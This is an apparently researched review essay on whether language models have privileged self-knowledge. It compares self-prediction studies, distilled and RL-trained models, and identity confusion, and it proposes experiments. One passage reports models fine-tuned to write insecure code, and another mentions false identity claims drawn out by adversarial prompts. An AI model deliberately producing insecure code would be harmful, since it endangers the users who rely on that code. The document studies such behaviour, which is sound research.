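Some behaviour is easy for anyone to forecast, so an accurate forecast alone shows little self-knowledge. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, therefore compared each model's predictions about itself with those of a second model trained to predict it. They gave the first model short prompts, such as a sentence to complete, and recorded its answers. They then fine-tuned it on 30,000 examples of questions about its own answers, such as what the second character would be or whether a number would be even. The second model was trained on the same facts about the first. Both then predicted the first model's answers on six sets of tasks that neither had trained on, without writing any reasoning.

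| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

This design controls for competence better than confidence scores do. Stated confidence predicts whether an answer is right, so the score depends partly on how well the model solves problems. Here the model predicts its own behaviour, which it could do perfectly even if it got every question wrong.

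Running the comparison in both directions also cancels any general difference in forecasting skill. Suppose the accuracy *A*ᵢⱼ of predictor *i* on target *j* is the sum of the predictor's skill *s*ᵢ, the target's predictability *t*ⱼ and, only when a model predicts itself, a self-advantage *a*ᵢ. For Llama (L) and GPT-4o (G), the skills and predictabilities drop out:

$$A_{LL} + A_{GG} - A_{LG} - A_{GL} = a_L + a_G$$

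The table gives 48.5 + 49.4 − 36.6 − 31.8 = 29.5 percentage points, or about 15 per model. If forecasting skill alone explained this, the same model would have had the best score in both columns.

GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it were only repeating what it learned in its earlier training, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

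The ability was narrow. Before the special training, only GPT-4o beat always guessing the most common answer, and only barely. GPT-3.5's advantage after training was only 0.8 points. No model could predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story it would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself (76.5% against 74.5%) at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer.

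Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its answer may internally work out that it would write "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models fail on stories, which are too long to work out before writing the first word. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but point out that it does not require the model to represent its own processing. Lindsey similarly attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions rather than to any awareness of how it works.

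If models predict their own behaviour by simulating themselves, the training method should matter little for short answers, because any model can run its own weights, whether they came from distillation or RL. A model cannot simulate thousands of tokens of reasoning this way, so to predict the result it would need to have learned how its attempts tend to turn out. RL is more likely than distillation to give an advantage on these longer predictions.

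### Similar models predict each other

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and this alone could produce a self-advantage. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models without fine-tuning them. In one experiment, they asked each model which of two sentences was grammatical and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of very similar models, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. This does not refute Binder and colleagues, whose models showed the ability only after training. But the GPT-4o and Llama models they compared are too different to rule out similarity as the explanation.

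*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) also found that models were no better at judging whether their own text came from a high or low sampling temperature than at judging this for other models' text.

Later training experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted its own changes exactly 83.4% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen3-8B's changes exactly 58.1% of the time. Without training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 8.9%.

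In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a much wider range of behaviour, taken mostly from real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function because its inputs were named "max" and "min", and the error nearly vanished when the experimenters renamed them "a" and "b". For each of the two target models, the team trained both the target and the other model on about 24,000 examples of whether such edits changed the target's behaviour. The other model did as well as the target in both cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage in predicting itself may be fragile, or may take more training data to appear when the behaviour is varied.

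Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much similarity can matter. They trained five models to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B, a base model:

| Model describing Llama 3.1 8B | Score on new features (out of 100) | Score on full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
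| Llama 3.1 70B (best version) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Close relatives of the target model did about as well as the target itself, while a much larger model did worse, so general ability is a poor explanation of these scores. The target had received no post-training before this experiment, so a model can learn to describe itself without RL or any reasoning training. A distilled model and an RL-trained model built from the same base are also close relatives, so each might predict the other almost as well as it predicts itself.

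A self-advantage can also appear without special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. A third model predicted the first model's behaviour better from the original explanation. This held for Gemma 3, the only family tested that does not reason at length, so the advantage does not require reasoning training. Because the substitute explanations came from other families, similarity between models could still account for the advantage.

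### What supervised training can teach

Some models can describe tendencies they have just acquired in training. Song and colleagues cite *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models then gave descriptions such as "The code I write is insecure." A model could produce such a sentence by recalling a similar statement, by inferring the tendency from its training examples as any reader could, or by drawing on whatever now makes it write insecure code. Only the last uses information that an outsider with the same examples would lack.

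Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) that makes guessing harder. Plunkett's team fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models reported those weights accurately. The models could not have guessed random weights from common sense, but they may have stored a fact about themselves during training and recalled it later, without monitoring how they made each choice.

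Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) note in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that models readily report a trait after training on documents that describe it, but rarely after training on transcripts that show it.

*Me, Myself, and π* used only demonstrations to teach Qwen3-8B to name the arbitrary words it puts first or second in its responses. Habit could explain its correct answers about first words. Predicting the second word is a better test because the model must put that word first in its answer, though a model that had learned to favour one of the 50 permitted words could still pass. It would help to ask the same model to predict a different model's first word, because repeating its own trained word would show that its original success was habit.

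The same paper compares released models on four tasks, including predicting a later word in their own response and identifying which of several similar questions led to a response. On average, models did better on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks (*p* = 0.02). In a test closer to long reasoning, GPT-5.2 predicted, without reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. However, asking the model to predict a considered choice could simply make it consider the dilemma more carefully, so this may not be self-prediction.

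In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that supervised training can connect a model's descriptions to its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, using labels that were correct for the model before training. A penalty kept its other behaviour close to the original, but some behaviour still changed, so some labels became false.

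Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though it had never trained on labels describing that behaviour. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more and its explanations fitted the original model better.

Guo and colleagues then taught the model answers to nonsense questions while continuing to train it on explanations of ordinary ones. It correctly explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, and it could not have been recalling training labels because it had never seen explanations for those questions. When the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, the effects on the answer and on the explanation were strongly correlated (0.89), which suggests that the model uses some of the same information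 for both.

Qwen3-8B explained its own behaviour better than it explained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's, even when it was trained on Llama's labels, which agreed with its own on only 53% of examples. In another experiment, where the labels contained random errors, the effect disappeared once agreement fell to 60%. Systematic errors from another model therefore seem to do less harm than random ones.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on explanations built from their own predictions, which raised the faithfulness scores of 13-billion-parameter models by 0.09 to 0.29. Training on the correct answers to the same tasks often changed the scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them. As with stated confidence, basing the training target on the model's own behaviour matters more than how well the model performs the task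 or who wrote the training text.

### Descriptions copied from a teacher

In distillation, the training text may describe the teacher rather than the student. For example, the statement "I learned to reason through RL" would be true of DeepSeek-R1 but false of a model distilled from it. The student can copy the teacher's statements about its own name, developer or abilities as easily as it copies a method for factoring polynomials.

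*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) distinguishes several forms of identity confusion, including claiming another model's name, naming the wrong developer and claiming another model's abilities. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, with some naming more than one. *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial prompts, found that most models with false identities claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

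These counts do not show that the models were distilled from those of the companies they named. General training data often mentions well-known AI products, and a model may invent an identity when it has no stored answer. Some models in *Just Ask* claimed more than one developer. They could have learned from several teachers, or they could have been guessing.

A model giving its correct name is equally weak evidence of self-knowledge. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tested Phi-4, which it describes as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT models, and found that it did not have the highest rate of identity errors. The paper attributes this to Phi-4's developers deliberately curating the identity data. Binder and colleagues give the example of "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which is true when GPT-4o says it but probably comes from its training data or prompt.

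Claims about ability are more useful because researchers can compare them with what the student does. No study appears to have measured how often distilled models claim their teachers' abilities as their own; the nearest evidence concerns copied confidence. Researchers could ask the student whether it would correctly answer questions that the teacher usually solves and the student usually fails. A "yes" might reflect general overconfidence, so the experiment would need two students with the same base model but teachers with different strengths. If each student's claims matched its own teacher's successes, copying would be the likely cause.

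Further training could then show whether the student has a model of itself or a copied description. If the student learned to solve some of the questions it had failed, a self-model should lead it to change its predictions on those questions, while a copied description would leave them the same.

### A test for distilled and RL-trained models

A self-prediction experiment could start with the nearly ideal pair described earlier, an RL model and a student trained on its correct answers. The existing 1.5-billion-parameter pair may be too small, so researchers should repeat the procedure with a base model of about 8 billion parameters, a size at which Li and colleagues found a self-advantage. To test whether a better-informed teacher harms self-prediction, they should also train a third copy of the base on a stronger teacher's traces, stopping when its accuracy matches that of the other two.

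Binder and colleagues' two-way comparison would not be enough on its own. It measures the combined self-advantage of two models, but cannot show which has more of it. Subtracting one model's lead from the other's doubles any difference in forecasting skill:

$$(A_{RR} - A_{DR}) - (A_{DD} - A_{RD}) = (a_R - a_D) + 2\,(s_R - s_D)$$

To avoid this problem, researchers could make a twin of each model, the RL-trained *R* and the distilled *D*, using the same procedure and a different random seed. A model and its twin should have nearly the same skill and are about as similar as two separately trained models can be, which answers Song and colleagues' objection. Researchers would train both on the same facts about the model, then have both predict its behaviour. The model's self-advantage is how much more accurately it predicts that behaviour than its twin does, on questions where the two behave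 differently.

The questions should cover short answers, where self-simulation could help every model, and the results of long reasoning, where a model's experience of its own attempts could matter. Before writing any reasoning, a model might predict which of two answers it will reach, whether its reasoning will exceed a set length, or whether removing a hint will change its answer. Having the model attempt each question several times would show how often each outcome actually occurs.

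Training a distilled model to predict itself gives it the feedback on its own behaviour that distillation lacked, and enough of this training could erase the difference under study. Researchers should therefore test the models before this training and after small amounts of it. In Li and colleagues' work on internal features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the examples, so any advantage one model has may be visible early.

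*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* describes a test that needs no training. A model is told that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong and must choose a different answer without seeing the first. Several models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral request to answer again. In two of the four models whose probabilities were available, the answers also became more random, so those models may have avoided the old answer without predicting it. Researchers could give the same test to a distilled and an RL-trained model, but they would also need to measure this randomness.

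The competing explanations predict different results for models with equal accuracy:

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| On-policy pressure drives self-knowledge | The RL-trained model has the larger self-advantage, especially on long reasoning and before much prediction training |
| Competence drives self-knowledge | All the models have about the same self-advantage |
| Feedback on the model's own behaviour is enough | Any early difference shrinks as the distilled models train on facts about themselves |
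| Distilled models copy their teachers' self-descriptions | The distilled models' wrong predictions about themselves often fit their teachers' behaviour |

More than one of these explanations could be true. If the RL-trained model took an early lead that later disappeared, that would suggest that RL supplies useful feedback but that supervised training can supply it too. If every model failed on long reasoning, as Binder and colleagues' models failed on stories, the result would not favour any explanation.

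The experiment would need many questions. With 2,000 for each model and accuracies near 60%, two self-advantages would have to differ by about 4 or 5 percentage points for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Binder and colleagues found self-advantages of 13 and 17 points between GPT-4o and Llama, but twins are far more alike, so theirs could be smaller.
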